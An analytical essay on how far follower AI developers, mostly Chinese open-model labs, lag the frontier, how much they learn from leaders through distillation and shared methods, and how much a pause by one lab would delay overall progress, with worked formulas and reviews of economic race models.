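Nobody has measured spillovers between AI developers directly. Researchers can measure how far other developers lag behind the leaders, and most do it with open-weight models because anyone can test those. Nearly all the best open models now come from China, so the lag of open models is almost the same as the lag of Chinese developers.

### Measured lags

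In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, where GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150.

For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May, identified the best open model then available, and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for chance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be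 higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Several others have also measured lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its test results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists some newer measurements.

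| Source | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models since January 2023 | Capabilities Index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models since January 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models in 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models in 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
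| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks, 2 of them non-public | 8 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The lag is longer on private tests, whose questions developers cannot easily see. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91, but on a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 60.

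The likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily towards public benchmarks, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Private tests can also underrate Chinese models, because testers often rent the models from outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

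AISI's range of four to seven months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model even when it came out. The seven-month figure in AISI's range comes from GLM-5.2. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on hacking seems to have shrunk. *How far behind are open models* finds the opposite trend across its benchmarks, with the lag smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and growing since.

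### Converting points into months

SCSP gives the gap between the best American and Chinese models in index points, read by eye from a chart of Epoch AI's data. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 (when R1 came out), and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 has 163 points and Kimi K3 has 158.

The frontier rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gap between Fable 5 and K3 equals four months of progress, and the nine-point gap in November 2025 equaled about seven.

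Lags estimated from release dates are less precise than this arithmetic suggests. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, has 157.7 points, and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, has 158.2. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. If K3 only matched GPT-5.4 Pro, it was over four months behind, and if it matched GPT-5.5, it was less than three months behind. These two estimates rest on a difference of half a point, but the index's margin of error for a single model is several points. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had unsettled American officials who took comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, but one model is not enough to establish a new lag.

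All of these lags measure how long ago the leader reached the level that followers have just reached. They don't predict how long followers will need to reach the leader's newest model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 on a different index, because the model had matched GPT-5.4. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while Fable 5, which was already on sale, scored 60. A short lag of this kind can falsely reassure the leader's rivals when the leader has just made a large jump.

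A gap between developers can shrink for purely mathematical reasons when it is measured in benchmark scores rather than months. Suppose that ten times as much compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.2, and that a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower scores 31 per cent when the leader scores 50, and 90 per cent when the leader scores 95. The gap falls from 19 percentage points to 5, although the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's compute.

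Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare two developers, one whose effective compute grows as *b*ᵗ and another whose compute grows more slowly, as *a*ᵗ. On any measure that has a maximum, such as a percentage score, the difference between the two eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a maximum, the difference persists unless the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is compute. A customer who wants a fixed task done correctly will therefore see followers catch up with the leader, but one who wants the longest possible task done, or who values each halving of the error rate equally, may never see them catch up. Under one standard formula, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

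Measuring the lag in months mostly avoids this problem. The lag depends only on when each developer first reached a given score, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. The measure breaks down on a benchmark where every developer already scores near the maximum.

### How often the lead changes hands

In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI led in April 2025 with o3, and xAI edged ahead in July with Grok 4. OpenAI regained the lead in August with GPT-5. Google took it in November with Gemini 3 Pro and again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI retook it within a month both times. Anthropic took the lead in June with Fable 5. The lead changed about seven times in 14 months, always among the same four American companies. At least two of the leads were smaller than 0.3 points, so they may have been due to chance.

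OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, because training and testing take much longer. It may have launched the model sooner because of Google. But a leading company that catches up within weeks has usually been developing its model in parallel, though it may also have learned from its rivals in earlier years.

### How fast the necessary compute falls

Followers can also catch up because reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold each year. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has estimated that it falls 16- to 60-fold each year.

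Estimates can differ widely depending on which developers are included. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the smallest training run that reached a score of 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after correcting for guessing. Among major developers, the compute used by the smallest such run fell 50-fold between early 2023 and the end of their data in March 2025. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Averaged over the 26 months, these are falls of about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

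There are two reasons to treat the larger figures with caution. First, 15 per cent is a low score, and a small developer can reach it with little compute by tuning a model to that kind of question. Second, the major developers' model with the lowest measured compute, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was made by distillation. Nvidia cut down a larger model and trained the remainder to imitate the original. The study counts only the compute for that last step, not the compute used to train the larger model. A fast fall in measured compute may therefore partly reflect greater use of distillation.

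### Shared methods and secret sauce

The main purpose of the MIT study was to find out how much of a model's performance comes from compute, how much from methods that the whole field shares, and how much from a developer's private advantages, or "secret sauce". Mertens and colleagues collected scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

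ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is the model's MMLU-Pro score as a fraction, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. *C* is training compute, which the researchers calculated from parameters and training tokens by the usual rule. The term *δ* has one value for each of three release periods. The term *ν* has one value for each of ten developers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and one for each of three groups of other developers, sorted by the size of their models. The term *ε* is whatever remains for the individual model.

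The fitted value of *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Dividing any other term by *β* gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. Models from the last period have a *δ* of 0.69 relative to models from the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. The study therefore estimates that, because of shared progress, a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last to get the same score.

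The middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, has a *δ* of 0.70, so by this measure shared methods improved a great deal in the study's first year or so and then not at all. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. This exclusion probably explains part of the stall, since reasoning was the field's main advance in late 2024. Reasoning is also the best example of a method that spread quickly.

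Differences between developers are larger than the shared gain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9, but the data include so few of their models that neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. Two models from the same developer can also differ greatly. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

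The equation counts the use of a teacher model as the developer's own advantage, which is the main difficulty in using it to study spillovers. Microsoft and Nvidia have the two highest values of *ν*. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and Nvidia distilled Minitron. Both companies were mainly using models that they or their partners had built, but if a developer distils a rival's model, the equation still attributes the spillover to the student's own advantage. Shared progress, on the other hand, overstates spillovers because it includes discoveries that several developers made independently and improvements in public data, as well as copying.

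The study attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. To get this figure, it compares the best model in its first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in its last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 per cent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and developers' advantages added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3.

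The comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute, because Llama 2 was not at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and it scores 13 points more than Llama 2 70B on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the comparison started from GPT-4, compute would have grown about 190-fold by GPT-4.5 instead of 5,000-fold. Its contribution would be 1.8 instead of 2.9, which is still more than twice that of shared progress. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and the study's value of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is an outside estimate, eight times Epoch AI's guess for Grok 4. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimated models, compute remained the largest factor. When they repeated it on a mathematics benchmark, they found an 11-fold shared gain and attributed about three-quarters of frontier performance to compute.

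Methods are also hard to separate from compute. If a method saves more compute as training runs grow, as the transformer did, the equation attributes part of its benefit to compute. Josephson suspects that most past algorithmic progress was of this kind. A laboratory still using 2016 methods could have bought the chips used to train GPT-4.5 and built a much worse model.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that a country or company without growing access to compute will fall behind at the frontier, and that technology may spread more slowly than people assume because some methods are private. Their results suggest that spillovers of methods matter most below the frontier, where they let followers reach an existing level of capability cheaply.

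### Whether followers can overcome a tenfold shortage of compute

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion in its essay on developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and doubts that they can out-invent the leaders. Small laboratories have more reason to try bold ideas that save compute, and less to lose if those ideas fail, but the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Copying helps the leaders as well as the smaller developers, and distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap by only a factor of a few.

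At first sight, lags of four to eight months contradict this argument. If compute matters so much, a developer with a tenth of it should be years behind. But the frontier moves so fast that a large difference in compute is a fairly short time. Suppose the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, both developers' compute grows *k*-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls *g*-fold a year. The follower's lag in years is then

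*L* = ln 10 / ln(*kg*)

Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025 imply that large training runs grew about fourfold a year, the rate used in the last column of the table. The middle column shows how long a follower would need to match a particular model if its own compute stayed fixed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag with fixed compute | Lag with compute growing fourfold a year |
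|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

With the most cautious estimate of progress and no help from distillation, a permanent tenfold shortage puts the follower 11 months behind. If distillation cuts the effective shortage to a factor of 2.5, the lag falls to a little over four months. The faster rates of progress give lags of five to seven months without adjusting for distillation, but they may already include its gains, so those should not be added again. Measured lags are therefore about what Epoch AI's argument predicts, and the follower stays close behind without being able to take the lead.

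Individual models fit the trend less closely. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150. A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed would explain a factor of only 1.7 over that time, leaving a factor of almost seven unexplained. Distillation and Moonshot's own engineering could both have contributed. Part of the gap may also not be real, because Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative and open models do relatively well on public benchmarks.

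Epoch AI weakly guesses that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has too. It doesn't expect Chinese developers to gain much ground over the next two or three years, since export controls limit their access to chips while American companies are building enormous data centres. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap may be widening. The leaders can also run more copies of better models to help with their research, which would increase their lead even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

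### Why a short lag doesn't prove a large spillover

A follower may be close behind because it learns from the leader, because it makes the same discoveries independently, or because both developers draw on the same chips, public data and university research. All three can produce the same lag, so the lag alone doesn't show how much the follower learned from the leader. Even SCSP concedes that benchmark data alone can't separate the effects of distillation from China's own progress.

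A follower with a steady six-month lag could have almost any dependence share, σ. A steady lag means only that both developers are moving at the same speed, so we can't tell from it whether the follower would keep that speed if the leader stopped.

| Reason for the short lag | What evidence would support it | What the follower loses if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | The lag grows after the leader restricts access, mainly in the skills the follower was copying | Much of its speed, once it has used up earlier work |
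| Independent discovery | The follower had the method before the leader revealed it | Little |
| Common inputs | Lags change with the supply of chips or public data, whoever leads | Little, unless the leader's spending pays for the inputs |

The three often occur together. DeepSeek had published GRPO before OpenAI announced o1, which suggests independent discovery, but o1 probably gave DeepSeek a reason to use more compute on the method. Zhipu's use of MLA is a clear spillover from DeepSeek, another follower.

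Differences between skills offer one way to separate the causes. A distiller should be strongest where it can collect many good answers and weakest where the teacher refuses to give them. Kimi K3 did well at programming, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind at exploiting software flaws, and its headline offers distillation as a possible reason. American developers block many requests for that kind of help, so the pattern is consistent with distillation, but also with Moonshot not having trained much on security. CAISI based its preliminary estimate for K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wide margin of error. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, although American agencies accuse its developer of distillation too.

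The history of the lag doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic alleges much heavier distillation in 2026 than anyone has documented for 2024, yet open models' lag on private benchmarks has grown since R1. One might expect the lag to have shrunk if distillation were the main force, but followers' relative supply of chips may have worsened over the same period, and the lag might have grown more without distillation.

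Anthropic's new defences provide a better test because they changed one channel on a known date. If the reasoning data they now block was important to distillers, the accused companies' lags should grow after October 2026, and grow more on programming and agent tasks, which the companies allegedly targeted, than on other skills. Comparing these companies with developers that did not distil Claude would help account for changes in how fast the frontier moves. Researchers would have to use private benchmarks and measure the lag in the same way before and after.

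Epoch AI published its hacking estimate for GLM-5.3 four days after Anthropic described the defences, so the estimate can only serve as a baseline. Models released in early 2027 may still depend on data that companies collected earlier. If lags in the targeted skills then lengthen by several months while lags in other skills stay the same, that will be good evidence of a large spillover. No change would be harder to interpret, since distillers might have switched to other companies' models or got round the defences unnoticed.

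## What happens to the overall pace when one developer slows: a worked model

Nobody yet knows the dependence share, σ. To show how much it matters, the model below calculates, for several values of σ, how far a pause by the leader would delay the frontier. The model is an original illustration with round numbers. It is not a forecast and has not been fitted to data.

### One leader stops

Let one unit of capability be what the frontier normally gains in a month. The leader has just reached level 0 when it stops for *T* months, and the nearest follower is ℓ months behind, at level −ℓ. Without the pause, the frontier would have reached level *T* in that time.

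At first the follower keeps its full speed, because it can still learn from what the leader has already released. It draws level after ℓ months, and until then the frontier doesn't move. For the remaining *T* − ℓ months it has nothing new from the leader to use, so it moves at 1 − σ. By the end of the pause it has taken the frontier to (1 − σ)(*T* − ℓ). The delay is the gap between where the frontier would have been and where it is:

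*D* = *T* − (1 − σ)(*T* − ℓ) = ℓ + σ(*T* − ℓ)

If the pause is shorter than the lag, nobody passes level 0 before it ends, and *D* = *T*. Each month of pause therefore delays the frontier by a full month until the follower draws level, and by only σ months after that. For a pause of 12 months, the delays in months are:

| Follower's lag | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
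| 1 month | 1.0 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Even if the follower learned nothing from the leader, a leader four months ahead would delay the frontier by four months if it slowed down. By the end of the slowdown, it would be eight months behind the follower.

The follower probably wouldn't keep its full speed until it reaches the leader's frozen level, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The economist Gan (2026) models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* by giving the follower a speed of *a* + *δG*, where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the fraction of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. If *a* is 1 − σ and the follower starts at full speed, catching up takes ℓ × [−ln(1 − σ)/σ] months instead of ℓ. With a lag of four months and σ = 0.3, that is 4.8 months, and the total delay rises from 6.4 months to 6.9. With σ = 0.6, it rises from 8.8 to 9.6. The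 simple formula therefore slightly understates the delay.

Gan considers a follower that is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. On these figures, 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. This would be a very high σ, but it isn't a measurement, because both figures are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94 per cent for a lag of four months and 58 per cent for a lag of eight.

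A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader whose speed is at least 1 − σ, the speed of the follower's own research. With σ = 0.3, the leader could work at 70 per cent of normal speed for a year and delay the frontier by 3.6 months, while its lead would shrink from 4 units to about 1.6. A complete stop would add another 2.8 months of delay, but the leader would lose its lead.

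### Near-equal rivals

When a rival is one month behind, nearly all of the delay depends on σ. The leader uses up its lead in the first month, and the remaining 11 months of the pause add only 3.3 months of delay if σ is 0.3. The leading American companies, which often overtake each other, are roughly in this position.

σ is also likely to be smaller when several companies share the front. Suppose a laboratory owes 30 per cent of its speed to three rivals in equal parts. If one of them stops, it loses only 10 per cent, and a year's pause delays the frontier by 2.1 months. If all the leading companies stop together, the nearest follower is whichever company comes next. Measured lags for open models suggest that it would be several months behind, and it would lose new work from all of the leaders at once. With a lag of six months and σ = 0.6, the delay is 9.6 months. So a joint pause can achieve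 several times as much as a pause by one company, even though each company does the same thing.

In a long pause, a company that has grown used to working without the leader's help may be a more serious competitor than one that is currently closer. If one rival is a month behind with σ = 0.6 and another is four months behind with σ = 0.1, then after a year the first has reached level 4.4 and the second 7.2. The second therefore sets the frontier, and the delay is 4.8 months instead of the 7.6 it would be with only the first rival.

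### What rivals gain when a competitor stops

Rivals may also gain from a pause. Customers who want a better model will look elsewhere, ambitious researchers may leave, investors may put their money into a company that is still growing, and a supplier may have chips to spare. According to Axios, the fear is that any laboratory that slows alone risks commercial and technological defeat.

Let ρ be the extra speed that the follower gets in this way, as a fraction of normal speed. Once it has drawn level, it moves at 1 − σ + ρ, and the delay becomes

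*D* = ℓ + (σ − ρ)(*T* − ℓ)

With *T* = 12, ℓ = 4, σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the delay is 5.6 months instead of 6.4. If the rival also has the extra speed while catching up, it draws level after about 3.6 months and the delay falls to 5.3 months.

When ρ equals σ, a pause delays the frontier by ℓ however long it lasts. When ρ is larger, each further month of pause shortens the delay. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, a one-year pause delays the frontier by 2.4 months, and a two-year pause doesn't delay it at all. With a pause of more than two years, the next advances would arrive earlier than they would have without a pause. That would require the rival to move faster than normal for a long time with nothing new from the former leader, which seems unlikely if chips are the main constraint and the paused company keeps its chips.

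ρ could even be negative, because rivals may relax when a competitor drops back. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When one laboratory slows a little, the others' chances of winning improve. If the prize is large, they then have less left to win by hurrying, and they slow down too. If it is small, they speed up. With three laboratories, the dividing line is a prize three times as large as what each company would be worth without it. A large reduction by one laboratory does make its rivals slow in Gan's main example, but only part of the way, so it achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

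### Stopping research, releases or publication

A developer that says it is slowing down may mean several different things, and each affects its rivals through different channels.

| What the leader stops | What rivals stop receiving | Effect on the frontier | Effect on the leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research on capabilities | New papers, models, demonstrations and know-how | Delay of *D* | Gone after about ℓ months |
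| Releases only | New outputs to distil, and most of the demonstration effect | Little delay, but the public frontier falls behind | Grows out of sight |
| Publication only | Written accounts of new methods | Almost none | Grows slightly, and customers can see it |

The formula describes a company that stops all research. Such a company produces nothing new that could leak, but rivals can still hire its staff and distil the models it already sells. It may lose few customers at first, as long as it keeps selling those models.

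If the company stops only its releases, its researchers keep working and the frontier, which includes internal models, keeps moving. The formula then gives the delay in what the public can use. Suppose rivals four months behind lose 30 per cent of their speed once they have caught up with the last public model. After a year, the best public model is at level 5.6 and the leader's internal model is at 12. The hidden lead has grown from 4 months to 6.4, and the public gets all of that progress at once when the company releases its model. In practice, σ is probably lower than in a full stop, because staff still carry new knowledge out and someone may steal the weights.

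Hidden progress also makes restraint harder to agree on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each pause or race at any moment. When the firms can see each other's capabilities, a firm that breaks a tacit pause soon provokes a response. If capabilities stay hidden until release, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to cheat.

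A company that only stops publishing changes little, because it still works at full speed, sells its models and lets rivals distil them. If papers account for 5 per cent of the followers' speed, its lead grows by about 0.6 months in a year. The effect is probably even smaller for the leading American laboratories, because they already withhold most of their methods.

### Catch-up after a pause

*D* is the delay on the day the leader starts work again. Whether it lasts depends on how fast progress is after that. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models of progress, where "overhang" means progress that a laboratory could make quickly once it was free to. In the first, an underlying curve describes what is possible at each date, and a laboratory that has paused catches back up to it. In the second, progress resumes at the old rate, so a laboratory that stops for a year stays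 a year behind its old path.

In the example with a 12-month pause, a four-month lag and σ = 0.3, the leader restarts at level 0, by which time its former follower has reached level 5.6.

| After the restart | Lasting delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| The old leader catches up to where it would have been | None |
| The old leader resumes at the old rate, and its rival returns to full speed | 6.4 months |
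| The old leader resumes at the old rate, and its rival stays at 70 per cent | 12 months, once the old leader has regained the front |

In the last case, the old leader takes almost 19 months to pass its rival. The middle case seems the most likely of the three, because spillovers now run from the rival to the old leader. The old leader can read the rival's papers, distil its models and hire its staff, which should bring it back to the new frontier fairly quickly. These spillovers would not take it to level 12, because no developer has reached that level yet.

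To go further than its rivals, a leader that paused would need resources that had built up during the pause, most obviously chips. Gan assumes that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months even while it pauses, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research at a given level of capability goes twice as fast after a year. In his example, a stretch of progress takes 18 months at full speed. A leader that first pauses for 36 months finishes in month 39.6, about 22 months late rather than 36. By the same formula, a 12-month pause would delay it by only a little over five months.

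AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. One way to approach this is to ask how much worse a training run the size of GPT-4's would have been in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute was the main thing missing in 2018, and a laboratory with a stockpile of chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the laboratory also needs the methods and experience that people built up in the years between.

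There are several reasons to expect only partial catch-up. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP will probably go better if the same team did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Progress also makes further progress easier, since better models bring in revenue, investors, recruits and data, and help with research. A laboratory that pauses misses some of this, so it may not have the extra chips that Gan assumes. Finally, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time from starting a project to releasing the product grows with compute, which makes it harder to skip several sizes at once.

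Ideas can build up during a pause too. But if most gains come from scale-dependent methods, as Forethought thinks likely, a pause that limits the size of everyone's training runs should leave fewer new methods to adopt when it ends. If only one company pauses, the others keep scaling up and finding methods, and the chip industry keeps growing, so catching up should be easier than after a general pause.

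When a pause is imposed through a legal limit on training runs, developers can catch up quickly only if they evade the limit or governments lift it suddenly. AI Impacts therefore prefers a limit that rises gradually to one that expires on a fixed date. It also worries that two years of progress in one jump would be worse than the same progress spread over two years, because society and safety researchers would have less time with each generation of models. Catch-up makes a pause less effective, but it benefits the developer that paused, which does not lose its lead for good if it can return to its old path.

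### Formal models of research races

Economists have modelled research with spillovers since long before the current AI companies existed. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, consider two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Firm *i*'s cost per unit is

*A* − *x*ᵢ − *βx*ⱼ

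where *x*ᵢ is its own research, *x*ⱼ is its rival's, and *β* is the spillover, between 0 and 1. Research costs rise with its square, and the price falls in a straight line as the firms produce more.

If the firms choose their research jointly but still compete for customers, they do more research than separate firms when *β* is above 0.5, and less when it is below. With large spillovers, a firm's research helps its rival so much that the firm does too little on its own. With small spillovers, much of the reason to do research is to take sales from the rival, and joint planning removes that reason. A joint project between AI laboratories might therefore speed up research if spillovers between them are large. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected one result to say that when *β* is small, firms that compete in everything do more research than firms that cooperate, even if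 the cooperation extends to production.

Their equations also show how a firm responds if its rival stops research but keeps selling. For convenience, the table uses *bγ* = 2, where *b* is how steeply the price falls with output and *γ* is how steeply research costs rise.

| Spillover *β* | Share of a firm's cost reduction that comes from its rival | Change in its own research when the rival stops | Change in its total cost reduction |
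|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | +19% | −1% |
| 0.8 | 44% | −10% | −50% |

The second column corresponds to σ, and the response in the third produces the offset ρ. When spillovers are weak, the firm that keeps going wins sales from its rival, so lower costs are worth more to it and it does enough extra research to make up almost all of the loss. When spillovers are strong, it loses more from the missing spillovers than it gains in the market, so it cuts its own research too. So σ and ρ may not be independent, and the rivals that depend least on the leader may also respond most strongly to its absence. But the model has only one round of research, so it leaves out leads, lags and catch-up, and its firms aim to lower their costs rather than advance the frontier.

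*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety and leaves out spillovers. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, if a team is indifferent to another team winning, to 1, if it considers that as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

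With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two fully hostile teams know both capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the stronger team can see when its rival is close and cuts safety to stay ahead. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. If a pause by one developer ends with several companies level, they may take more risks afterwards than a leader with a comfortable margin would have done. However, Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single choice, so nobody in their model can pause, and the speed of progress plays no part.

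Fudenberg and Koh do let firms pause. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits whenever the more capable one is above it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace themselves without government intervention. In between, either outcome is possible. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, while a leader that has gone far enough above the threshold pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Even a purely selfish leader may therefore pause, but only while its lead lasts. In the worked model, such a pause falls in the range where *D* = *T* and a month's pause delays the frontier by a full month. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out spillovers, so σ is zero for their follower.

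### What the worked model leaves out

The formula treats a pause only as a change in one company's speed. But a leading laboratory that made the large sacrifice of shutting down its research for safety reasons would also give evidence that it meant its warnings. That could persuade governments to regulate the others or make an international agreement easier to reach, and the delay might be much longer than *D*. Rivals might also lose interest in a line of research that its best-known supporter had abandoned. On the other hand, a government that saw a foreign competitor take the lead might respond by supplying money and chips, which would shorten the delay. No value of σ or ρ captures these effects, and they could be larger than all the effects the formula includes.

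AI systems that do research may lower σ. Suppose a follower gets 0.7 of its speed from its own work and 0.3 from the leader's. If its own models double what its researchers can do, its own work contributes 1.4 and the leader's still contributes 0.3, so σ falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. For a 12-month pause and a four-month lag, the delay falls from 6.4 months to 5.4. A follower with few chips would gain less. A follower that rents the leader's model for its research becomes more dependent on the leader, but it would lose that help only if the leader withdrew the model from sale.

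Faster research also makes months an unreliable measure of a lead. In Gan's example, the first half of the capability range takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A three-month lead would be a small difference in capability at the start of that period and half the range at the end.

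## The dispute over slowing alone, and the pauses of 2026

People who want AI to advance more slowly still disagree about whether one laboratory should slow down by itself. Some of their arguments depend on how much rivals learn from the leader, and others on how rivals and governments would react to a pause. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, which provides a little evidence for judging these arguments.

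### The case against slowing alone

One contributor to an online debate about pausing AI concluded that it would be bad for a careful leading laboratory to slow down alone. Dangerous AI would arrive slightly later, but the laboratory would become irrelevant, and less careful developers would build the systems that mattered most. The laboratory would also use up its lead too early. If it stayed in front, it could slow down later, when models were close to being dangerous and extra time was more useful.

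This argument assumes that σ is small, and it also depends on timing. The same writer thought a joint slowdown by all the leading laboratories would be bad if it came early and very good if it came late. A lead is worth saving only if the laboratory that holds it eventually uses it, so someone who thinks models are now close to being dangerous could accept the whole argument and still want the leader to slow down.

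Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition has some logic, because a month's pause delays the frontier by a full month only if the leader is still ahead when the pause ends. But the leading American laboratories have recently been so close together that a company with this policy would seldom have to pause.

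In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that a laboratory could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in the lead. It said everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

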